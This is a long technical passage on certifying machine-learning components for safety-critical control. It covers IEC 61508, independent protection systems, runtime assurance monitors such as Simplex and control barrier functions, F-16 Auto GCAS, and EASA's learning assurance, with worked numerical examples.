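People who hold this view often cite IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, whose current edition dates from 2010. A table in its part on software gives a recommendation for each design technique at each SIL. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the entry for "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", which is "NR", or not recommended, at SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) notes, the technique is "neither recommended nor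 not recommended". A developer may still use an NR technique, but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

Engineers disagree about what this entry covers. Fault correction means that software detects a failure in the control system and works out how to continue. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the entry therefore doesn't apply to a model that does the controlling itself. They would let such a model use up part of the failure rate that the SIL allows. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) is stricter. It treats repeated training as a form of "dynamic reconfiguration", which the same table also marks NR, and concludes that learned components cannot meet the standard directly.

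Braband and Schäbe's reading fits the wording better, but it helps a developer less than it seems to. A model inside a safety function still has to meet the rest of the standard, which is a bigger obstacle than one line in a table. For example, an assessor must be able to trace the requirements through the design.

A third edition is close. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition sorts algorithms into three technology classes, which come from the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety:

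- Class I: developers can meet the existing safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that close the gap.
- Class III: nobody has yet identified methods that would.

The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* applies the standard to class I. It applies the standard to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm. The IEC's list of significant changes to the software part includes an annex of guidance on data-driven systems, but no new ratings of AI by SIL.

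The new edition would therefore provide a way to use some learned models in safety functions, with much of the detail in another document, TS 22440, which is also unfinished. ISO/IEC records show that the part of TS 22440 that gives examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. A pedestrian detector's class depends on whether adequate methods exist, and Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate such systems for safety-critical use.

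### A furnace with two sets of sensors

Suppose the owner of a gas furnace lets a learned model control the fuel and air, to heat more steel with less gas. The model reads dozens of measurements and adjusts the burners every few seconds. A separate protection system has its own temperature sensors, simple logic and shutoff valve. If the furnace reaches 950 °C, the logic cuts the current to the valve, and a spring closes it.

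The furnace standard ISO 13577 already requires much of this arrangement. The protection system's sensors must be independent of process control, and the safe state must come from "de-energized circuits only". The two systems may exchange information as long as this cannot compromise protection.

The furnace overheats dangerously only if the model drives it past the limit and the protection fails at the same time. If the two events are independent, the earlier calculation still applies. With one excursion a year and protection that fails once in 2,000 demands, the owner can expect one accident in 2,000 years.

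This calculation doesn't hold if the model and the protection system share a sensor. Suppose the sensor sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. The model adds fuel because the furnace seems too cool, and the protection system does nothing for the same reason. The owner could then expect an accident about every 50 years, however reliable the valve is. The American nuclear rules on separation allow some sharing, but only if the protection system still meets all its requirements after a shared component fails.

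Engineers can also test simple logic in full. Suppose a protection system has three temperature sensors, each with 4,096 possible readings, and trips when at least two readings are above the limit. The sensors can produce about 69 billion combinations of readings, but the logic first compares each reading with the limit separately, and the vote then uses only the three yes-or-no results. An engineer can therefore test every reading on every sensor (3 × 4,096) and every combination of votes (8) in 12,296 tests, which take less than four hours at one a second. A neural network mixes its inputs at every layer, so nobody can split up its tests in this way.

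The equipment also has few ways to fail. A sensor can stick, a wire can break, a relay contact can weld shut and a valve can jam. Engineers can list these faults and decide what should happen after each one. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorize their logic circuits and readily see when one is not working as expected.

None of this requires anyone to understand the model. The owner can retrain it every night without repeating the tests on the protection system, as long as the hazards and the protection system's connection to the model stay the same. The owner does need to know how often the model causes an excursion, but can count ten excursions a year from the plant's logs. A dangerous failure expected once in 10,000 years is much harder to measure because it will almost certainly not appear in them.

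However, even a complete analysis of the logic can miss hazards. If the model learns to heat and cool the furnace so quickly that the lining cracks, the temperature trip will not act as long as every reading stays below 950 °C. The owner has to look for such hazards before installing the model, and either add protection against them or limit how fast the burner output can change.

This weakness becomes more serious when many machines depend on each other. The chain of generator disconnections in the Iberian blackout was a failure of conventional protection, and a learned model would not obviously have done better. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for uncertainty it can model statistically struggles with cascading failures, which go beyond its training assumptions. They recommend bounded autonomy for AI in critical infrastructure.

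### Advice that operators always follow

One objection is that advice can turn into control. If a model recommends new settings for 40 valves every five minutes, the operator has 7.5 seconds to check each one. After a few months of good recommendations, most people would probably approve the whole list. The three nuclear regulators warn of this kind of complacency, in which a person stops being an effective backup because the system usually works. A later section examines the evidence on over-reliance.

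For any hazard that the separate protection covers, it should limit the harm from operators relying too much on the model's advice. The furnace valve closes at 950 °C whether or not the operator checked the advice, so the owner may lose some production, but over-reliance shouldn't cause an explosion.

A learned model outside the safety function can still weaken the protection through its advice. Suppose a shutoff valve develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault goes unnoticed for about half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is broken when needed is about 1 in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3. If a maintenance model advises testing only every three years because the data look healthy, and staff follow that advice, the chance rises to about 1 in 670, which is SIL 2.

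Whether such a tool needs a safety rating depends on how people use it. Braband and Schäbe write that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. But *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), in describing the scope of IEC 61508, lists a decision support tool "where erroneous results may affect safety" as an example of a safety-related system. These statements are compatible if "can override" means that the person has the time and information to notice an error. The valve example would meet that condition if an engineer recalculates the failure probability before changing the schedule. If nobody does, the advice is effectively part of the safety function, and supporters of the cautious view would have to exclude the model from this job too to be consistent.

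The objection also extends to whole industries. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) that AI is becoming essential to running the American energy grid and keeping transport safe, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. They expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would give people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

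Separate protection solves only part of this problem. It can shut down a waterworks safely when the model fails, but that leaves the town without water. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator whose forecasting model runs in a distant data centre could lose access to it during a blackout, when the operator needs it to help restore power.

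A supporter of the cautious view can reply that the operator should keep the older controls working and have staff practise with them, as CISA also advises. This is reasonable, but the upkeep and practice cost money every year and help only in emergencies. Pendleton and colleagues want action now because they expect changes to become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into the infrastructure.

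### Running closer to the trip

A model may improve output by using up the safety margin. Suppose the furnace's old controller aimed for 900 °C, and the temperature varied around that with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The trip at 950 °C was five standard deviations away. If the variation follows a normal distribution and each hour brings one independent fluctuation, these fluctuations alone would trip the furnace about once in 400 years.

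The model moves the target to 920 °C because steel heats faster there. The trip temperature is now three standard deviations away, and the furnace reaches it about 12 times a year. With the one demand a year from other causes, the protection system has to act about 13 times a year. It still fails once in 2,000 demands, so the expected time between accidents falls from 2,000 years to about 150. The owner may also have to assess the protection against a different reliability target, because IEC 61508 no longer classes a safety function as low-demand when demands exceed one a year.

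CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give a less direct example, in which an AI system analyses maintenance data for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often without good cause. Each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should. The regulators use the example to show that an AI system can raise the risk even if its failure seems to have little or no direct effect on safety.

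An owner can manage this problem without trusting the model. The safety calculation already assumes a number of demands per year, so the owner can count the actual trips and switch the model off if they exceed that number. Ordinary software can also reject any target above, say, 905 °C. The next section covers this kind of limit in detail.

A good model might even reduce the number of trips. If it halves the standard deviation to 5 °C, a target of 920 °C is six standard deviations below the trip temperature, a wider margin than before. However, the normal distribution is a poor guide so far from the average and does not account for serious mistakes by the model, so the trip log is better evidence than the formula.

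### Recognizing a pedestrian

The hardest objection is that some safety functions, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, have no simple version. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes this point about mobile robots and other autonomous machines, which commonly depend on machine learning. It argues that functional safety standards make it harder to introduce suitable safety concepts for these machines because the standards do not consider machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. It proposes that developers instead argue, case by case, that their chosen safety measures are sufficient.

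Supporters of the cautious view can often replace the difficult problem of recognizing people with an easier one. A light barrier around a factory robot stops the machine when anything breaks the beam, so it doesn't need to recognize a person. According to *AI at work*, a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI recommends classic safety functions of this kind for safety-critical uses. Railways use fences and platform doors to keep people off the track, so the train doesn't have to identify them.

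The easier question, whether anything nearby could move into the car's path, is not useful on an ordinary street. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. If a simple sensor made it brake for anything within that distance that could move into its path, it would stop for every person on the pavement and make little progress. At 10 km/h the car needs only about 2 metres to stop, so the same rule might work in a car park or on a factory site.

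The cautious view therefore leaves a carmaker with three options: drive very slowly, use a route that people cannot enter, or keep a human driver responsible for braking. Its supporters can point out that nobody has to automate a street, but human drivers also kill pedestrians. If cars with learned detectors killed fewer, keeping the detectors out would lead to more deaths. The regulators make the same kind of comparison in their glove box example, where they weigh a lower radiation dose against a negligible risk. For a car in traffic, the risk is not negligible, and the carmaker would need a credible estimate of how often the detector fails.

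## The case for containing a model with a simple, verified monitor

Under the second view, a learned model may control dangerous equipment directly, as long as a simpler component can overrule it in time. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It resembles the furnace trip in the previous section, but a trip usually stops the process until a person resets it. A runtime monitor may take over for a few seconds, move the system away from danger and then hand control back to the model.

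Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, made the general argument in a Digi.no opinion piece, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", 2026). Agrell points out that safety engineers have never assumed people or parts to be flawless, and sees no reason to wait for flawless AI. The AI on an autonomous ship may misjudge the ship's surroundings and choose a course that makes a collision more likely, so the rest of the ship has to detect the error and intervene. Agrell suggests independent monitoring, fixed limits that the AI cannot cross, human override and automatic intervention. The article doesn't explain how the rest of the ship would detect the error, a problem control engineers have worked on for about thirty years.

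### Simplex, and a lesson from sorting

The best-known design is Simplex, and an early account of it is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi. A Simplex system has an advanced controller that nobody has to trust, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, a monitor that watches for danger, and a switch that connects one of the two controllers to the equipment. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, writes that the combination keeps the safety of the simpler controller and gains the features of the advanced one.

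Sorting a list shows why this can work. Suppose a program has to sort 10,000 numbers. Bubble sort, a beginner's method, needs up to about 50 million comparisons, but an engineer can prove that it is correct. A new program might need only 130,000 but might have bugs. The computer can run the new program on a copy of the list, then check that the result is in order and contains the same numbers. If the check fails or the new program takes too long, the computer runs bubble sort on the original list, so the final answer is correct whatever the new program does.

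A monitor for physical equipment has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm, because half a second of a car's acceleration cannot be discarded like a badly sorted list.

### The last moment to switch

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that break no safety rule now from those that also let the system avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The recoverable set, which control engineers usually call the safe set, contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

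For a vehicle at distance *d* from an obstacle, with speed *v* and brakes that slow it at a rate *b*, the recoverable set contains every state in which

*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*b*

The right-hand side is the braking distance. If the vehicle starts inside the set and brakes fully, it stays inside, because the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. The guarantee depends on this property, which Hobbs and colleagues call forward invariance.

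At each check, the monitor calculates where the model's command could take the system before the next check. If the system could leave the recoverable set in that time, the monitor must switch to the fallback immediately.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback, so stronger brakes make it larger. The fallback also has to end in a state where the system can remain. A car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. Engineers can calculate the whole recoverable set in advance for simple systems. For complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check whether it reaches safety. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run.

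### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Suppose a learned model drives a vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes slow the vehicle at 6 m/s², but take 0.2 seconds to start working. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the model may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks. If the monitor decides not to intervene, the worst case runs as follows:

1. Until the next check, the vehicle accelerates for 0.1 seconds. It travels 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.51 m and reaches 15.2 m/s.
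2. The monitor now cuts the power and orders full braking. During the 0.2-second delay, the vehicle covers another 15.2 × 0.2 = 3.04 m.
3. The brakes stop the vehicle in 15.2² / (2 × 6) = 19.25 m.

The braking distance from 15 m/s is 18.75 m, and the delay and the time between checks add about 5 m, for a total of 23.8 m. If the vehicle is any closer than that, the monitor cannot wait for the next check.

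This calculation assumes perfect measurements, a dry road and an obstacle that stays where it is. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Changed assumption | Distance at which the monitor must intervene |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8 m |
| The distance sensor may read 0.5 m too high | 24.3 m |
| The speed sensor may read 2% too low | 24.7 m |
| The vehicle keeps accelerating during the brake delay | 24.9 m |
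| The monitor checks every 0.2 seconds | 25.9 m |
| The obstacle moves towards the vehicle at 1 m/s | 26.6 m |
| A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 33.4 m |

With both sensor errors, continued acceleration and a wet road combined, the distance becomes 36.8 m. A monitor that always uses this figure will brake 13 m earlier than necessary in good conditions. Passengers will notice the early braking, which is the same drawback of caution described earlier for shutdown systems.

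A monitor can be less restrictive if its margin fits the current conditions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculate recoverable sets in advance for many different conditions, and their monitor then assembles the set for the current conditions. In the driving example, the monitor would use 33.4 m only when the road might be wet. It would need to detect those conditions reliably, so the safety argument would have to cover another sensor.

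### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A monitor can use a control barrier function to change the model's command only as much as safety requires, which is less crude than braking fully at the last moment.

The engineer first chooses a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, which is the distance left over after full braking. The filter then accepts a command *u* only if

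d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes under that command and *α* is a positive number that the engineer picks. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it. When the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so the system cannot leave the set. (Hobbs and colleagues give a more general version, in which *α* is an increasing function.) If the model's command *u*_model breaks the condition, the filter picks the permitted command with the smallest value of (*u* − *u*_model)².

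For the vehicle, the command is the acceleration *a*, and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b* (*αh*/*v* − 1)

Suppose the vehicle is 40 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s, and *α* is 0.5 per second. Ignoring the brake delay, the margin *h* is 40 − 18.75 = 21.25 m, and the highest permitted acceleration is 6 × (0.5 × 21.25 / 15 − 1) = −1.75 m/s². If the model outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter brakes at 1.75 m/s² instead. If the model is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change the command. While *h* is zero or more, the condition never requires more than 6 m/s² of braking, so the vehicle can always meet it.

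*α* determines how early the filter acts. With *α* at 0.5 per second, the filter starts to limit an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 58.75 m away. With *α* at 2 per second, it does not start until the obstacle is 28.75 m away, and then has to brake harder.

Engineers disagree about whether these filters cause chatter, the rapid switching back and forth that can wear out brakes and motors. Hobbs and colleagues recommend the filters partly because they avoid chatter. Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness, because small fluctuations near the edge of the set can turn the constraint on and off. These views are compatible, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to a noisy sensor.

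Jäger and colleagues also raise three objections that are harder to answer. First, for many machines, the search for the smallest correction has no reliable upper limit on computing time, and a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Second, constraints can conflict so that no command satisfies all of them, as could happen in the driving example with an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind. Third, somebody has to find *h*, which is easy for a vehicle on a straight road but remains an open problem for complicated machines with limited brakes or motors.

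### What happened on an F-16

The best evidence that a monitor of this kind can save lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors an aircraft flown by a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the path a recovery would take from the aircraft's current position and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

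In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground at many angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that the system would not annoy pilots if it acted with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

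Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If this means that it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, it would fall within SIL 1, the lowest grade. That is a great improvement for a pilot who would otherwise have no protection, but it would not be enough for a model that required the monitor to intervene every week. Keeping an unconscious pilot from hitting the ground is also a fairly easy task for a monitor, because the terrain is fixed and the Air Force has mapped it.

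Jäger and colleagues tested a learned controller on a small wheeled robot that follows a path. They trained a model to copy recorded driving and gave the robot several verified fallback controllers, so the monitor could choose whichever would recover fastest. They tested the design first on the robot's equations of motion, then in a detailed simulator and finally on the physical robot. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. This shows that a monitor can run fast enough on a small onboard computer, although a delivery robot that leaves its path is much less dangerous than a car that does.

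### Insulin that nobody can take back

How well a monitor works depends largely on how quickly the fallback takes effect. For a large battery connected to the grid, the fallback can be almost immediate. Suppose a model charges a 10-megawatt-hour battery at up to 5 megawatts, and the charge must stay below 90%. If the monitor checks once a minute, the charge can rise by 0.8 percentage points between checks. If the estimate of the charge can also be wrong by 3 points, the monitor has to stop charging at about 86%. This protects the battery, but if hundreds of batteries use the same rule and stop together, they could cause the kind of collective disconnection that contributed to the Iberian blackout.

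Insulin is harder because a pump cannot remove a dose it has already delivered. In the earlier example, each unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. If glucose is 130 and must not fall below 70, the monitor can allow (130 − 70) / 50 = 1.2 units beyond the background need, minus any extra insulin that has not acted yet. If the true glucose could be 15% lower than the reading, the limit drops to 0.8 units.

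This rule also blocks doses that the person needs. A meal might require five units, which the monitor would block unless someone had entered the meal. But if the monitor relies on users' entries, a wrong one can cause an overdose. A maker therefore cannot use the simplest version of the rule on patients, and has to decide which human inputs the monitor may rely on.

### Checking a pedestrian detector against written rules

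The driving example assumes that the monitor has an accurate distance to the obstacle. A learned model often supplies that distance, so the monitor has to check the model's perception as well as its commands.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write a safety requirement as a formula about signals that change over time, and a program turns the formula into a small monitor. They tested FAME on a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required any object the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

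They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs. In the difficult runs, the network failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of them (93.5%). In one of the caught failures, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because an object it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

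These results are promising, but the test was small. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate in ordinary runs could be as high as 3.6%. If each run represented a minute of driving, that would allow about two needless alarms an hour. If a detector failed dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor missed 6.5% of those failures, about 6.5 would go undetected per 100,000 hours, while SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in that time.

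The two failures the monitor missed matter more than the percentages. In both, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. The monitor can check this rule in a simulator, where it can look up which objects are real pedestrians, but on a street it would need a second detector, probably another learned model.

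Yang and Wang also suggest rules for other industries. In a power grid, for example, the energy leaving a point in the network should not exceed the energy entering it, after allowing for storage. They present these rules as patterns to try, and tested only the driving rule. The grid rule looks more promising than the pedestrian rule in one respect, because meters can measure every quantity in it.

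### Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

Another kind of monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without interpreting the model's answer. Engineers call an unfamiliar input out-of-distribution. The simplest of these monitors raises an alarm when the model's confidence is low. Others compare the network's internal signals with those that the training images produced. Such a monitor might detect snow in a camera image if the training images were all taken in summer, without anyone having written a rule about snow.

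The difficulty is choosing the alarm threshold. Suppose engineers choose one that flags 5% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, the monitor raises 30 false alarms a minute. They could set it to raise an alarm only after five flagged images in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 90 hours if the errors were independent. But consecutive video frames look much alike, so false alarms arrive in clusters and the real rate will be far higher. Waiting for five images also takes half a second, in which the vehicle from the earlier example travels 7.5 m.

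A model's errors also don't always coincide with unfamiliar inputs. It may handle its first snowy street well and then miss a pedestrian on a sunny one. Yang and Wang point out that detectors of unfamiliar inputs depend on the particular model and dataset, and do not guarantee that the system meets any stated requirement. They are useful for triggering a slowdown or a request for help, but weak as the last barrier before an accident.

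### The standard for unmanned aircraft

Aviation has gone furthest in turning runtime assurance into a standard. ASTM first published F3269 in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, from organizations including the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explained the reasoning behind the revision.

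The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. This can be a learned model, a commercial product whose source code nobody can inspect, or a human pilot. The designer surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more fallbacks, called recovery functions. The standard also adds an input manager, absent from the original Simplex design, that checks data before the trusted parts use it. How rigorously the designer must develop all of these depends on how dangerous a failure of the complex function would be.

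The model operates inside two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the safety system has failed. The monitor acts at the inner limit, and the gap has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the driving example, the outer limit is the obstacle and the inner limit is 23.8 m from it.

ASTM also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a fallback can solve it. The aircraft may rely on the system only in those conditions. Suppose fog limits the vehicle's distance sensor to 30 m. At 20 m/s, the monitor would have to intervene 40 m from the obstacle, before the sensor can detect it, so the vehicle is outside its coverage and has to slow to about 17 m/s.

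F3269 gives designers a structure to follow, but following it does not amount to approval. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. ASTM also advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed model.

### Can the model change freely?

Hobbs and colleagues make the strongest claim for this approach. They argue that the safety guarantee holds whichever model the designer chooses as the controller, so engineers can change the model without repeating the verification. If they are right, even continual learning is acceptable, as it was for the furnace model, which its owner could retrain every night. ASTM claims only that upgrades after certification should need few changes to the approval.

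The mathematics supports the strong claim as long as its assumptions hold, and a new model can violate them. The 23.8 m figure assumes that the vehicle accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² between checks. If an update lets the model accelerate at 4 m/s², the monitor has to intervene at 24.4 m. The acceleration limit should therefore come from the motor or separate software, not from how the old model drove.

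A new model can also trigger the monitor more often, which raises the accident rate, as it did for the furnace that ran closer to its trip. The same remedy applies, as the owner can count interventions and withdraw a model that causes too many. The claim is therefore weaker but still valuable, since the owner can change the model without new proofs as long as they watch what happens afterwards.

### Sensors, hazards and fallbacks

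The monitor cannot be more reliable than its sensors. ASTM allows the monitor to use only data that the input manager has validated. In ASTM's example, a compass reading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. That check would reject a reading of 400 degrees but accept 90 when the true heading is 270. Comparing several different sensors catches more of these errors, unless the same fault or attack affects them all.

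Someone also has to specify the hazards a monitor checks for. A rule such as "stay 30 metres from the other aircraft" is easy to turn into a formula, as is a limit on temperature, voltage or battery charge, but "do not alarm the passengers" is hard to formalise. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. A monitor that prevents collisions will not stop a model from blocking an ambulance unless someone has specified that hazard too.

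Handling several hazards at once is harder still. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary to avoid the ground. A single monitor that accounts for both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more to build and is harder to verify.

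The fallback has to work in any situation where the monitor can trigger it. Auto GCAS, for example, must not pull up during aerial refuelling or landing, when the manoeuvre could cause a crash. Some fallbacks have caused harm in service, and a later section covers those cases.

### Who checks the checker?

Hobbs and colleagues ask what happens if the monitor itself needs a monitor. Engineers usually address this by making the monitor simple enough to verify by ordinary methods. They can do this for the vehicle because its monitor compares a measured distance with the result of a short formula. If the monitor is a neural network, they have two models, instead of one, whose failure modes they cannot list and whose requirements they cannot trace.

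Machine learning can still help build a monitor. For example, a neural network may propose the function *h* for a control barrier, and engineers can then try to prove that it meets the condition everywhere it has to. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for fallbacks. An untrusted program searches for an escape route, and a simple check accepts the route only if it is safe. If the program finds nothing new, the vehicle follows the last route that passed. In both cases, as with the sorted list, trust in the result depends on the check.

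This approach needs a check that is easier than the task. A computer can confirm that a list is in order much faster than it can sort one, and a radar can detect a solid object 24 m ahead without identifying it. Nobody has an equally simple way to confirm that a camera image contains no pedestrian. A radar can partly compensate by making the car brake for any solid object in its lane. But a car that also braked for everyone on the pavement would hardly move, as the previous section explained, so for those people the carmaker needs evidence that the pedestrian detector itself is reliable.

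## The case for certifying a frozen model by how it was built and tested

The third view is that this evidence can come from how the engineers built and tested the detector. Certifiers cannot trace a requirement to a neural network's parameters as they would to lines of code, so supporters would trace it through the data, the training and the test results. Once the model passes, the developers freeze it and, as with any other part, nobody may change it without going back to the certifier.

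This idea is most developed in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls it learning assurance. The term covers all planned work that shows, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new data. EASA studied the problem with Daedalean, a developer of camera-based landing guidance, in two projects that ended in 2020 and 2021. EASA has since described a full process in a concept paper, and published Issue 02 of it in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual certification projects.

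### Data for a runway detector

Engineers often draw a development project as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side from testing small parts to testing the whole system. EASA's process for learned models is W-shaped because it has two Vs. In the first, developers collect data, train a model and test it. In the second, they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again.

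Suppose a company wants to build a camera system that finds the runway and outlines it on the pilot's display. It first sets a requirement, such as finding the runway in at least 99.5% of images taken during daytime approaches. It also has to define the operating envelope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a research case study on runway detection, assumes that the runway has distinctive markings, is unobstructed, and is the only one the aircraft is in position to land on. Closely spaced parallel runways could violate the last assumption, so someone would have to keep the system switched off at airports that have them.

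The company then lists the conditions that could affect the image and divides each into bands:

| Condition | Bands |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 5 |
| Sideways offset | 5 |
| Approach angle | 3 |
| Height of the sun | 4 |
| Direction of the sun | 4 |
| Runway surface (dry, wet, patchy snow) | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 3,600 combinations, or cells. EASA suggests counting the data points in each cell to see where the data are thin. If the company wants 50 images in every cell, it needs 180,000 images. The number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added, and 12 conditions with four bands each would give almost 17 million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle for anyone who has to show that the data leave no gaps.

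EASA also wants written requirements for the data, covering where they came from, how accurate the labels are and whether anything could have corrupted them. The company may add synthetic images where real ones are scarce, but the test images should ideally be real.

Next, the company divides the data into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the model, and saves the test set for the end. Assigning each image at random would put pictures of the same runway in several sets, so a model that had only memorised 200 runways would score well but fail at the 201st. The researchers in the case study avoided this by assigning whole runways to either training or validation.

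During training, the company records its choices, such as the network's structure and the software it used, and shows that it can reproduce the result. It also checks that small changes to the training data don't produce a very different model. Then it runs the model on the test set. If the model fails and the developers improve it in response, they have used the test set to guide the design. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set.

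### Generalisation and robustness

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data its developers had. EASA measures the gap between the model's error on the training data and its expected error in service. It requires the applicant to state a limit on this gap, in the form "with probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the gap is smaller than *ε*".

One way to calculate such a limit uses only the number of training examples, *N*, and a measure of the model's flexibility called the VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of examples that models of that type could label in every possible way. The gap is then smaller than

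√( [*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N* )

For a large neural network, *d* can be in the millions. When *d* and *N* are both one million, the formula gives 0.83, so a model with no training errors could still be wrong 83% of the time in service. Even with a billion training images, the limit is about 9 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to use for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

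The alternative is to rely on the test set. If the model misses the runway in 10 of 10,000 independent test images, the company can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 0.17%. This bound holds however complicated the model is, but only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service.

EASA also distinguishes stability from robustness. A model is stable if small, ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise don't change its answer much. It is robust if it keeps working in adverse conditions, including fog, snow and cases at the edges of the operating envelope. Robustness tests must also include inputs from outside the envelope and adversarial inputs, which a later section covers.

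### Freezing the model and testing it on the aircraft

After training, the developers turn the parameters into constants and remove everything the model needed only for learning. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machines that trained it. This conversion can change the model's outputs. For example, if the aircraft's computer stores each parameter less precisely, a runway score of 0.503 might become 0.497, and a display with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer show the runway.

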